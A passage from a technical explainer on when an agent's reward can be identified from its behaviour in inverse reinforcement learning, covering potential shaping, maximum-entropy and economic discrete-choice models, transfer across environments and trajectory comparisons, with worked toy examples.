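The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, or equals zero once the task has ended. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies from a given starting state stays the same.

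Suppose the traveller gets a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for every other move. Let Φ(A) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The reward for reaching A becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the reward for leaving it becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The reward now comes on arrival instead of departure, but from home the trip through A is still worth 0.9. No record of these trips could show which of the two rewards the traveller has. The difference would matter if the road out of A were closed, because only a traveller rewarded for arriving would still have a reason to go there.

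Researchers first studied shaping, which gives a learning agent extra rewards for progress, as a way to speed up training. Poorly chosen bonuses can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. If the traveller can return home from A and receives a bonus at each arrival, the best policy may be to shuttle back and forth forever. With the potential above, the 0.9 for reaching A is followed by a penalty of 1 for leaving, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so a round trip gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

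Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy whatever the environment. This is compatible with the much larger class that Skalse and colleagues found, because their class is for one known environment. For example, cutting b from 0 to −50 does not alter the behaviour of a traveller who already prefers A, but it would alter the behaviour of someone who could reach something worth 20 only through B.

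### What inferior choices reveal

Now suppose the traveller goes to A on 71% of days and to B on the rest. A perfect traveller's choice changes only when the better trip becomes the worse one, so it shows which trip is better but not by how much. A noisy traveller chooses the better trip more often as the gap in reward between the trips grows. With noise of a standard size, a gap of 0.9 produces 71% and a gap of 2 produces 88%, so the observer can calculate the gap from the frequency.

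Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a demonstrator's behaviour reveals about its reward when it follows the maximum-entropy model. In this model, the demonstrator receives in each state its reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The entropy is zero when the demonstrator always takes the same action in that state, and log 2, about 0.69, when it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

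Let V(s) be the best total the agent can expect from state s, including bonuses, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] be the same total if it starts with action a. The best policy under this model is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

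Every reward that fits the behaviour must therefore have this form. Conversely, replacing V with any function v still gives a reward that fits. For this reward, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for V gives v(s), because the action probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation that defines the agent's values. That equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's value function and π is its policy.

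The observed policy therefore does not constrain v, which has one free number per state. Any two rewards in the class differ by potential shaping. Noisy behaviour leaves only |S| numbers free, compared with all |S| × |A|, within limits, for perfect behaviour.

The table shows four choices of v for a traveller who goes to A 71% of the time, with λ = 1.

| v at home, A, B | Reach A | Reach B | Leave A | Leave B |
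|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.24, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.34, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers in the first two rows are drawn to A, and the one in the third row wants to avoid leaving B. In every row the trip through A is worth 0.9 more than the trip through B, and the behaviour determines only this difference.

In the last row, each reward is the logarithm of a probability. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that if an analyst considers only rewards of this form, a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning becomes equivalent to fitting the demonstrator's policy directly, so inferring a reward adds nothing to imitation. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make the related assumption that v is constant, which treats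 the demonstrator as someone who never looks ahead. An analyst cannot detect this error from the data, since a constant v fits as well as any other.

Prior knowledge can remove some of this freedom. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and keep only the members of the class that have this form. If the observer knows that the traveller cares only about arrivals, v must be zero at both towns, and reaching A must be worth exactly 0.9 more than reaching B.

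A deadline also helps identify the reward, as it did for regulators, if the reward does not change over time. Shehab and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid, where the agent had four actions and 15 steps, and each move succeeded with probability 0.9. Its behaviour determined all 100 rewards, one for each action in each cell, up to a common constant. This was no longer true when the agent could not stay in the same cell. The likely reason is that an agent that moves to a neighbouring cell at every step alternates between black and white cells, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard. A bonus for black cells then adds the same total to every path from a given start.

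### How far the noise can be trusted

The extra information comes from assumptions about the noise. If λ is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. A traveller with twice the noise and twice the gap also goes to A 71% of the time. The ratio between two gaps also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Under the logistic curve used above, frequencies of 71% and 88% imply that the second gap is 2.22 times the first. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratio is 2.12.

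Noisily rational choice differs slightly from maximum entropy in that the agent chooses using ordinary values, which assume perfect choices later and include no bonus for randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy again determines the reward up to potential shaping. (Both models leave a further ambiguity for rewards that depend on the next state.) They also show that noise gives the observer better coverage, since an agent that takes every action some of the time eventually visits every state it can reach.

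Both models leave the same kind of freedom in the reward, but the same behaviour can correspond to a different class of rewards under each. Suppose that no move earns any reward, but A has two exits and B has only one. A noisily rational traveller goes to each town half the time. A maximum-entropy traveller with λ = 1 goes to A 65% of the time, because having a choice of exits there adds a bonus of 0.69, discounted to 0.62 at home. An observer who wrongly assumed that this traveller was noisily rational would conclude that something at A was worth 0.62, and potential shaping could not turn that inferred reward into the true one.

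### The same result in economics

Economists had reached the result of Cao and colleagues almost two decades earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. This is the standard economic model of repeated decisions such as whether to retire, change jobs or have a child. The agent in this model never makes mistakes. Each action's payoff is r(s,a) plus a shock that the agent sees and the economist does not, such as a friend's invitation to town B. Economists commonly assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that simplifies the mathematics.

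Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the maximum-entropy model with λ = 1 give the same equations for values and choice probabilities. The proof uses the fact that, when Gumbel shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best of several actions is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), which is V(s) in the maximum-entropy model. Having two equally good exits is again worth an extra 0.69, this time because the traveller will know on the day which one suits better. Recent work, such as van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, treats the two models as a single estimation problem.

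No record of behaviour can therefore show whether the traveller goes to B on 29% of days because they like variety or because they have good reasons that the observer cannot see.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined how much an economist must assume. Rust had already shown in 1994 that these models are not identified in general. Magnac and Thesmar proved, for two periods, that exactly one set of payoffs fits the data once the economist has fixed three things:

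- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the agent's present and future preferences for one reference action

If the economist fixes them differently, another set of payoffs fits equally well.

When a choice has no future consequences, behaviour determines the difference in payoff between any two actions. In a dynamic problem, it determines only the difference between whole courses of action. In one course, the agent takes some action now and the reference action next. In the other, it takes the reference action both times. In both, it makes the best choices from then on. At home, behaviour determines the gap of 0.9 between the trips, but not how much of it comes from arrival and how much from departure.

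The discount factor is ambiguous for a similar reason. A forward-looking agent behaves exactly like some agent who cares only about the present, as the traveller who receives a reward of 0.9 on arrival at A illustrates. To estimate the discount factor, Magnac and Thesmar need two situations in which an action has the same current value, in their sense, but different prospects afterwards. A difference in behaviour between the situations then shows how much the agent cares about the future. Even if researchers know when the problem ends, they must still fix preferences for the reference action in every period.

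### Anchor actions and their price

When economists fix the reward of one action in each state, they call it the anchor action. Kang's example is a bus operator who can replace an engine at a known price. Setting the anchor's reward to zero in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives

v(s) = −λ log π(anchor|s) + γE[v(s′)],

where the average is over the states that follow the anchor action. This is the value of taking the anchor action forever, for an agent that receives −λ log π(anchor|s) at each step. The equation has exactly one solution, and inserting it into the formula gives every other reward. Intuitively, a state in which the agent rarely takes the anchor action must offer something better, so it gets a high value.

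Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no behaviour. That is correct for fitting the data, but *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that the anchor can affect predictions.

A firm decides each year whether to operate in a market. When it operates, it earns 1.5 before a fixed cost of 0.5. Entering costs 10, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 8. The discount factor is 0.9, and payoffs are in units of the noise. There are two states, in the market and out of it, so the firm's behaviour leaves two numbers undetermined. Setting the payoff of staying out to zero is natural and settles one of them. To settle the other, an economist without data on costs might set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly,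 including its entry in 30% of the years it starts outside the market. But they give different forecasts for the effect of a subsidy that pays 10% of the entry cost.

| | Fixed cost | Scrap value | Entry cost | Subsidy | Entry rate with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 42% |
| Scrap value set to zero | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 0 | 13 | 15 | 1.5 | 49% |

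If the economist ignores the scrap value, entry looks less rewarding than it is, so the estimated entry cost must be lower to explain why firms enter. If the economist ignores the fixed cost, the market looks more profitable than it is, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value must both be higher. The potential here is a number k for being in the market, which lowers both the entry cost and the scrap value by k. A subsidy set at ten per cent of the entry cost will then be the wrong amount, because it is calculated from an incorrect estimate.

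Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model of entry and exit. Setting the fixed cost to zero made the predicted effects of a proportional subsidy on turnover and welfare too large. Setting the scrap value to zero can make the estimated entry cost negative. The subsidy then moves that cost closer to zero, which makes entry less attractive, so the predicted effect has the wrong sign.

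A fixed subsidy that adds 1 to the payoff of entering leaves the three versions different only by potential shaping, so they all predict an entry rate of 42%. Earlier work had established that predictions agree for any change that adds known amounts to payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that they also agree when an action is removed from the agent's options. When one group of agents is given another group's payoffs, the predictions agree only in special cases. Even if all compatible payoffs predict the same behaviour, they may imply different gains or losses for the agents.

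Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied the problem using real data on American farmland. In 2013, Scott had estimated how landowners decide whether to plant crops, setting some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland sale prices as a direct measure of the value function, which choices alone do not determine. With this added data, they rejected Scott's assumption that those switching costs were zero. Both versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting crops was raised, as a tax on fertiliser would do, they predicted responses in opposite directions.

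## More environments: what they resolve and when a recovered reward transfers

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland prices to get information that landowners' choices alone could not provide. An observer can also get new information by watching the same agent under different conditions, for example at the walkers' fork after the dog has moved away.

### Ambiguity of units and ambiguity that experiments remove

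Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much ambiguity such experiments can remove. Their agent always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state. The observer can change which actions the agent has and where they lead.

No experiment can remove all the ambiguity, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, since it concerns only the reward's unit and zero point. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

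To remove the effect of units, they rescale each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Listing the view, a plain path and the dog in that order, Ana's reward is (1, 0, 0). Ben's is (0, 0, −1), which becomes (1, 1, 0). A walker with the reward (10, 5, 5) has Ana's reward in other units, since it also rescales to (1, 0, 0). Ana and Ben still differ after rescaling, because Ana values the plain path the same as the dog, while Ben values it the same as the view.

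An experimenter can find that position by offering a choice between the plain path and a gamble that leads to the view with probability p and to the dog otherwise. A walker who values the plain path at 0.3 takes the gamble at p = 0.5 and refuses it at p = 0.25, so the experimenter can infer that the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further choice can halve the interval, and ten choices narrow it to less than 0.001. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who is free to design the transitions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as possible. If only a fixed list of environments is available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

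A constant reward fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh require an algorithm to find the true reward only if it is not constant.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the experimenter can also add known rewards to a task. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. If the person stays even when the experimenter subtracts 0.4 from the reward for staying, the state's original reward must be at least 0.4. A single demonstration provides this comparison for every state, so the number of tasks needed for accuracy ε grows only as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Because the added rewards are in known units, they also fix the scale of the recovered reward, leaving only its zero point undetermined.

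Usually nobody can choose the tasks so freely, so Amin and colleagues also study a learner that must act for a person in whatever tasks come up, such as driving to work or fetching coffee. The person gives a demonstration only when the learner's plan is more than ε worse than the best one. With d unknown reward parameters, their algorithm needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) demonstrations, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

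The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. A correction shows that the person's policy is better than the learner's under the true reward, although it is no better under the central one. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, so the algorithm finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half and continues from its centre. With ten parameters, each correction shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4%.

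The bound limits mistakes without limiting ambiguity about the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough to act well on every later day, but the reward remains as uncertain as it was after the first.

### Two environments or two discount rates

A single policy of a maximum-entropy agent leaves one number v(s) per state undetermined. Suppose now that an observer knows the policies of two agents with the same reward, whose environments or discount factors differ. Let w₁ and w₂ be changes to the two agents' values. They can go unnoticed only if they change the shared reward in the same way, which means that

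w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a.

Constant functions always solve these equations, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if there are no other solutions, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. There are |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, so a few actions with sufficiently different effects can be enough to rule out other solutions.

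Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

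If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. Subtracting the equations for two actions shows that the expected next value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must be the same under both. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. Rolland and colleagues note that, if a reward that depends only on the state exists, a single agent's policy determines it exactly when the same condition holds.

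The example of the traveller who goes through town A on 71% of days shows what a second discount factor adds. The table lists three rewards that are indistinguishable at γ = 0.9 and what an impatient traveller would do under each.

| Reward | Trips through A, γ = 0.9 | Trips through A, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for leaving A | 71% | 62% |
| 0.9 for reaching A | 71% | 71% |
| −1 for leaving B | 71% | 62% |

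The impatient traveller's choices distinguish a reward for reaching A from a reward for leaving it. But every trip has exactly one exit, so we can't tell from the choices whether the traveller likes the exit from A or dislikes the exit from B, and this small environment therefore fails the rank test.

### Why nearly identical environments do not help

If the two environments are the same, the left and right halves of the matrix are identical and its rank is only |S|. Any function w then gives a solution w₁ = w₂ = w, so the second agent adds no information. If the environments differ slightly, the rank may rise to 2|S| − 1, but setting w₁ = w₂ = w still almost solves the equations. The two sides of the equations then differ only in proportion to the difference between the environments, and a small error in the data can hide this gap.

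Suppose the two travellers have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, and the true reward for leaving A is 1. They go through A on 71.1% and 70.9% of days. To estimate how much better it is to leave A than to leave B, the observer divides the difference between the inferred values of the trips by the difference between the discount factors, 0.01. If the observer overestimates the first frequency by one percentage point, the estimate rises from 1 to 5.9. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error raises it only to 1.12.

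Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest, since the constant functions always make the smallest zero. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for transition probabilities estimated from data. If each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, the second smallest singular value must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 2.5ε.

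Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the rank test passes but the inferred reward can still be the exact opposite of the true one. An agent moves between an ordinary state and a pleasant one with a reward of 1. In the first environment, its actions have no effect. In the second, one action in the ordinary state lowers the chance of reaching the pleasant state by β. The rank test passes for every β above zero.

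With β = 0.01, the agent avoids that action 50.2% of the time. An agent that dislikes the pleasant state would avoid it 49.8% of the time, and this difference equals one standard error only after about 12,000 observed choices. The difference is much larger in a third environment, where the agent can stay in the pleasant state or leave it. There, the agent stays 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the opposite reward.

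Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between two environments' directions. In each environment, the reward can change in certain directions without affecting behaviour. If one of these directions is nearly parallel to one from the other environment, a change along it is hard to detect in either. They prove that two experts are enough for approximate transfer to any transition probabilities if the angles are large enough and the data are accurate enough. A single expert can be enough if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one.

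Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this always happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does, even if it changes differently in each environment. A walker who loves sunshine gets the same amount of it on every path, so the walker's choices don't reveal that preference. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the agent's control, but it would matter if the walker could move to a sunnier town.

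### When one environment is enough

A single environment can be enough to recover the reward if the agent faces a deadline and the reward stays the same throughout. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when this happens for maximum-entropy agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes. From a given start, such an agent takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The path frequencies therefore determine the differences between the paths' total rewards, but one must still work out the reward of each step from these differences.

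This is impossible on the chessboard-coloured grid if the agent must change cells at every step. If it can also stay where it is, some paths spend more time on one colour than the other, and their frequencies show which colour it prefers.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which the agent can get from any state and action to any other. With a long enough deadline, the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of all possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1. One place where the agent can stand still is enough, because standing still is a loop of length 1. They advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay put. A computer can check the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

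Randomness in the environment can prevent this. Kim and colleagues point out that if the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, the agent can't act on a preference for one state over another. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random environments in which the agent has enough control, meaning that in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent effects equals the number of possible next states.

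Assumptions about the reward can replace further environments. Rolland and colleagues simulated firms that invest in response to productivity shocks they cannot influence. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover a general reward. But when the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same data determined all three weights exactly.

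If the reward may change over time, demonstrations in one environment leave one number undetermined for every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose two ways to choose among the many rewards that fit. The first picks the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline and allows a change only when a single reward can no longer explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The second looks for the fewest features whose weighted sums can produce the reward at every step. Their algorithm solves an easier, approximate version of this problem. Both methods can recover the true reward if it is as simple as they assume, but a good fit is no evidence that it is, since more complicated rewards fit equally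 well.

### Opponents who respond

When an agent responds to someone else, that person's behaviour is part of the agent's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it noisily. In one application, a ranger plans patrols against a poacher.

Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days, at random. A bold poacher gets 1 from hunting there whether or not the ranger is present. A cautious one gets 2 if the ranger is away and 0 otherwise. Both expect 1 from hunting and 0 from staying home, so both hunt on 73% of days. If the ranger patrolled the north every day, the bold poacher would still hunt on 73% of days, but the cautious one would hunt on only half. The ranger cannot predict this difference from records of the old patrol, however long they are.

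In this example a different patrol would have distinguished the poachers, but Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single leader strategy reveals enough. Whichever one the leader keeps using, the strategy planned from the inferred reward may fall short of the best by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm varies the leader's strategy, each time choosing the one expected to reveal the most about the follower's reward. After K rounds this shortfall is proportional to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. In simulated patrols, their algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better.

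### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Whether shaping causes problems when a robot moves from simulation to a factory depends on which variables the recovered reward takes as inputs. If they are the state, the action and the next state, the reward can include a separate shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each possible next state. These terms then cancel along every trajectory in the factory too, so the best policy under the recovered reward is also the best under the true reward.

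Many methods instead store a function of the state and action only. The formula for rewards that fit a maximum-entropy policy has this form. The shaping term in it is an average over the next states of the old environment, γE_old[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). The new environment would need an average over its own next states, so each action carries an error of

γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)]).

The traveller's true reward is 1 for leaving A. At first the north road leads to A and the south road to B, so a shaped reward of 0.9 for taking the north road explains the behaviour perfectly. Then roadworks swap the destinations. The south road is now better under the true reward, but a traveller following the inferred reward would still go north. If the 0.9 had been attached to arriving in A instead, that traveller would go south.

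It also has to cover steps that were impossible in the old environment. If the road out of A has closed and the traveller gets stuck there, the trip is worth nothing, so a reward of 0.9 for arriving, with no later penalties, overstates its value. The complete shaping formula adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for every further step in A. These penalties have a discounted sum of −0.9, which cancels the reward for arriving. The discount factor must also stay the same. At γ = 0.5 the trip is worth 0.5, but the shaped reward for it is still 0.9.

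Rewards that depend on the next state have another ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. Suppose a ferry docks at the east or the west pier with equal probability. One passenger gets a reward of 1 at either pier, and another gets 0 at the east pier and 2 at the west. Both expect a reward of 1 from the crossing, so they make the same choices whatever the alternatives. If the ferry later docks only at the east pier, the crossing is still worth 1 to the first passenger but 0 to the second. Someone who had wrongly attributed the first passenger's reward to the second would then choose the ferry for the second passenger over a bus ride worth 0.5.

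Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target function L(s,a), some redistributed reward is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment but has expected value L(s,a) in the new one wherever the probabilities differ. For example, if the ferry's odds shift from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of the east, the average of payoffs of −19 in the east and 21 in the west falls from 1 to −3. The result applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including all the policies discussed so far.

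A small change in the environment can cause such damage only if the payoffs are extreme. If the passenger's payoffs are known to lie between 0 and 2, the crossing must be worth between 0.8 and 1.2 after the same shift.

A more basic objection, which Skalse and colleagues raise themselves, is that the theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. This restriction loses no generality in a fixed environment, where one can replace the payoffs by their average. But if a passenger cares which pier they reach, that average changes with the odds. One could instead attach the payoffs to standing on each pier, which makes the reward a function of the state. The two passengers would still be indistinguishable if the piers were always equally likely, but watching them on a second ferry with different odds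 would tell them apart.

Most transfers don't require the reward to be fully identified. For maximum-entropy agents whose reward depends on the state and action, Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for transfer to a particular new environment. Every change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in all the observed environments must also leave it the same in the new one. If this condition holds, any reward that fits the observed experts gives the right policy in the new environment.

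One experiment tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never fully identifiable because the agent could not influence the wind. After four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under new wind conditions. In a simulation of firms, the reward inferred from two fairly stable environments also predicted investment when productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large, even without the assumption about sales and capital.

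*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide where to collect demonstrations. Its setting is a laboratory that can cheaply change the friction or mass of objects but must pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. The algorithm first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations in the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

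After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known. In other environments, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are collected in the available ones. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

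### Choosing a reward when several remain

Without further environments, one still has to choose a reward. The margin and entropy rules give the same reward whatever its intended use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead make the choice depend on that use. According to Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's description of this approach, the best choice may even lie outside the set of rewards that fit.

Suppose an observer must choose one of three new paths for a walker who is either Ana or Ben, without knowing which. The first path has a view and a dog. The second is plain. The third has a partial view, which adds 0.7 to Ana's reward, and a dog behind a fence, which subtracts 0.3 from Ben's.

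| Reward used | Path chosen | Loss if the walker is Ana | Loss if the walker is Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | View and dog | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's | Plain | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | Partial view, fenced dog | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average limits the loss to 0.3, but it is neither walker's reward, so it would be the wrong answer for someone who wanted to know why the walker goes left.

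## Comparisons of whole courses of action: rank order and size of difference

An observer can also show people two trajectories and ask which is better. Demonstrators choose their actions before knowing how they will turn out, so their choices depend only on averages over the possible next states, whereas people judging trajectories see what actually happened. The two ferry passengers board equally often, but if they compare a crossing that ended in the west with one that ended in the east, only the passenger who gets more at the west pier will prefer the west. People can also compare trajectories that no sensible person would choose, or that the judges themselves lack the skill to carry out.

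### Ordinal and cardinal information

Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 1.5 for one judge and 0, 1 and 10 for another. Both judges rank them in the same order, but they choose differently between the middle trajectory for certain and an even gamble on the worst and the best. The gamble has an expected return of 0.75 for the first judge, who takes the middle trajectory, and 5 for the second, who takes the gamble.

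A comparison of two trajectories can record only which is better (ordinal information) or also how much better it is (cardinal information). If the outcome of every action were certain, a complete ranking of trajectories would be enough to pick the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, the best action also depends on the sizes of the differences. Decision theorists have long asked whether such sizes mean anything. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine ordinalism, the doctrine that accepts only utility functions that represent rankings, and distinguish several ways of rejecting it. One of these, which they attribute to Patrick Suppes, treats utility as a measure of differences in preference but keeps it tied to people's choices.

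Gambles can measure the differences, as they did for the walkers' plain path. Each judge chooses between the middle trajectory for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The first judge is indifferent when the chance of the best is 2/3, and the second when it is 1/10. If the worst trajectory has value 0 and the best has value 1, the middle one is therefore worth 2/3 to the first judge and 1/10 to the second. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles, if they satisfy a few consistency conditions, determine a utility function up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

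Skalse and colleagues restated this result in terms of rewards. Multiplying all returns by a positive number is the same as multiplying the reward by it. Adding a constant to all returns is the same as potential shaping with equal potential in every starting state, because shaping changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ(s₀). If the potential differed between two starting states, the difference could be detected by comparing trajectories from the two.

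The translation assumes that the judge ranks gambles by their expected return. A judge who dislikes risk for its own sake would demand more than a 2/3 chance of the best trajectory, so the observer would overestimate the value of the middle trajectory.

### What each kind of comparison determines

A judge's mistakes can provide cardinal information too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, applied here to returns, the judge prefers the first of two trajectories with probability

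P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures how consistently the judge follows the returns. With β = 1, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. An observer who has seen the same pair compared many times can calculate the difference:

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the judge also compares fragments of trajectories, these frequencies determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the formula gives the reward of that step. Of the two travellers described earlier, the first gets 1 for leaving town A and the second gets 0.9 for reaching it. They make identical choices between trips, but when they compare going from home to A with an empty fragment, the first prefers going half the time and the second 71% of the time.

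If the judge compares only full trajectories from a starting state, the observer can measure each return only relative to that of a reference trajectory. The observer then cannot detect shaping whose potential is equal in every starting state, and again cannot tell the two travellers apart.

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less, because the observer gets only a ranking. How much less depends on the environment. For example, a machine might have two buttons that give rewards of 1 and 1.9, with a discount factor of 0.9. Pressing the first button twice is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the judge is indifferent between that and pressing the second button once. Every reward that fits this judgement must keep the ratio of 1.9, so only the scale is unknown. In an environment where the agent makes one rewarding move and gets nothing afterwards, any positive reward for that move produces the same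 ranking.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between gambles on full trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments | The scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
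| Noiseless ranking of full trajectories | At least the scale and the same shaping; in some environments more |

The table leaves out impossible steps and steps that no trajectory from a starting state reaches, because the judge never sees them. Skalse and colleagues do not have an exact answer for the last row.

Except for noiseless rankings, these sources leave only ambiguity that cannot change the best policy. They also suit transfer to new environments better than demonstrations do. Judges evaluate each outcome separately, so shifting reward between the east and west piers would change some comparison. The remaining shaping stays harmless when the transition probabilities change, as long as the discount factor stays the same and no new steps become possible.

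### Reading size from frequencies

The inferred sizes of the differences depend on the assumed noise, as they did for demonstrators. If β is unknown, the scale of the differences is unknown too. If the form of the noise is also unknown, the choice frequencies may not reveal the sizes at all. For example, a judge who presses the wrong button 10% of the time chooses the better trajectory of any pair 90% of the time, whether the difference is small or large.

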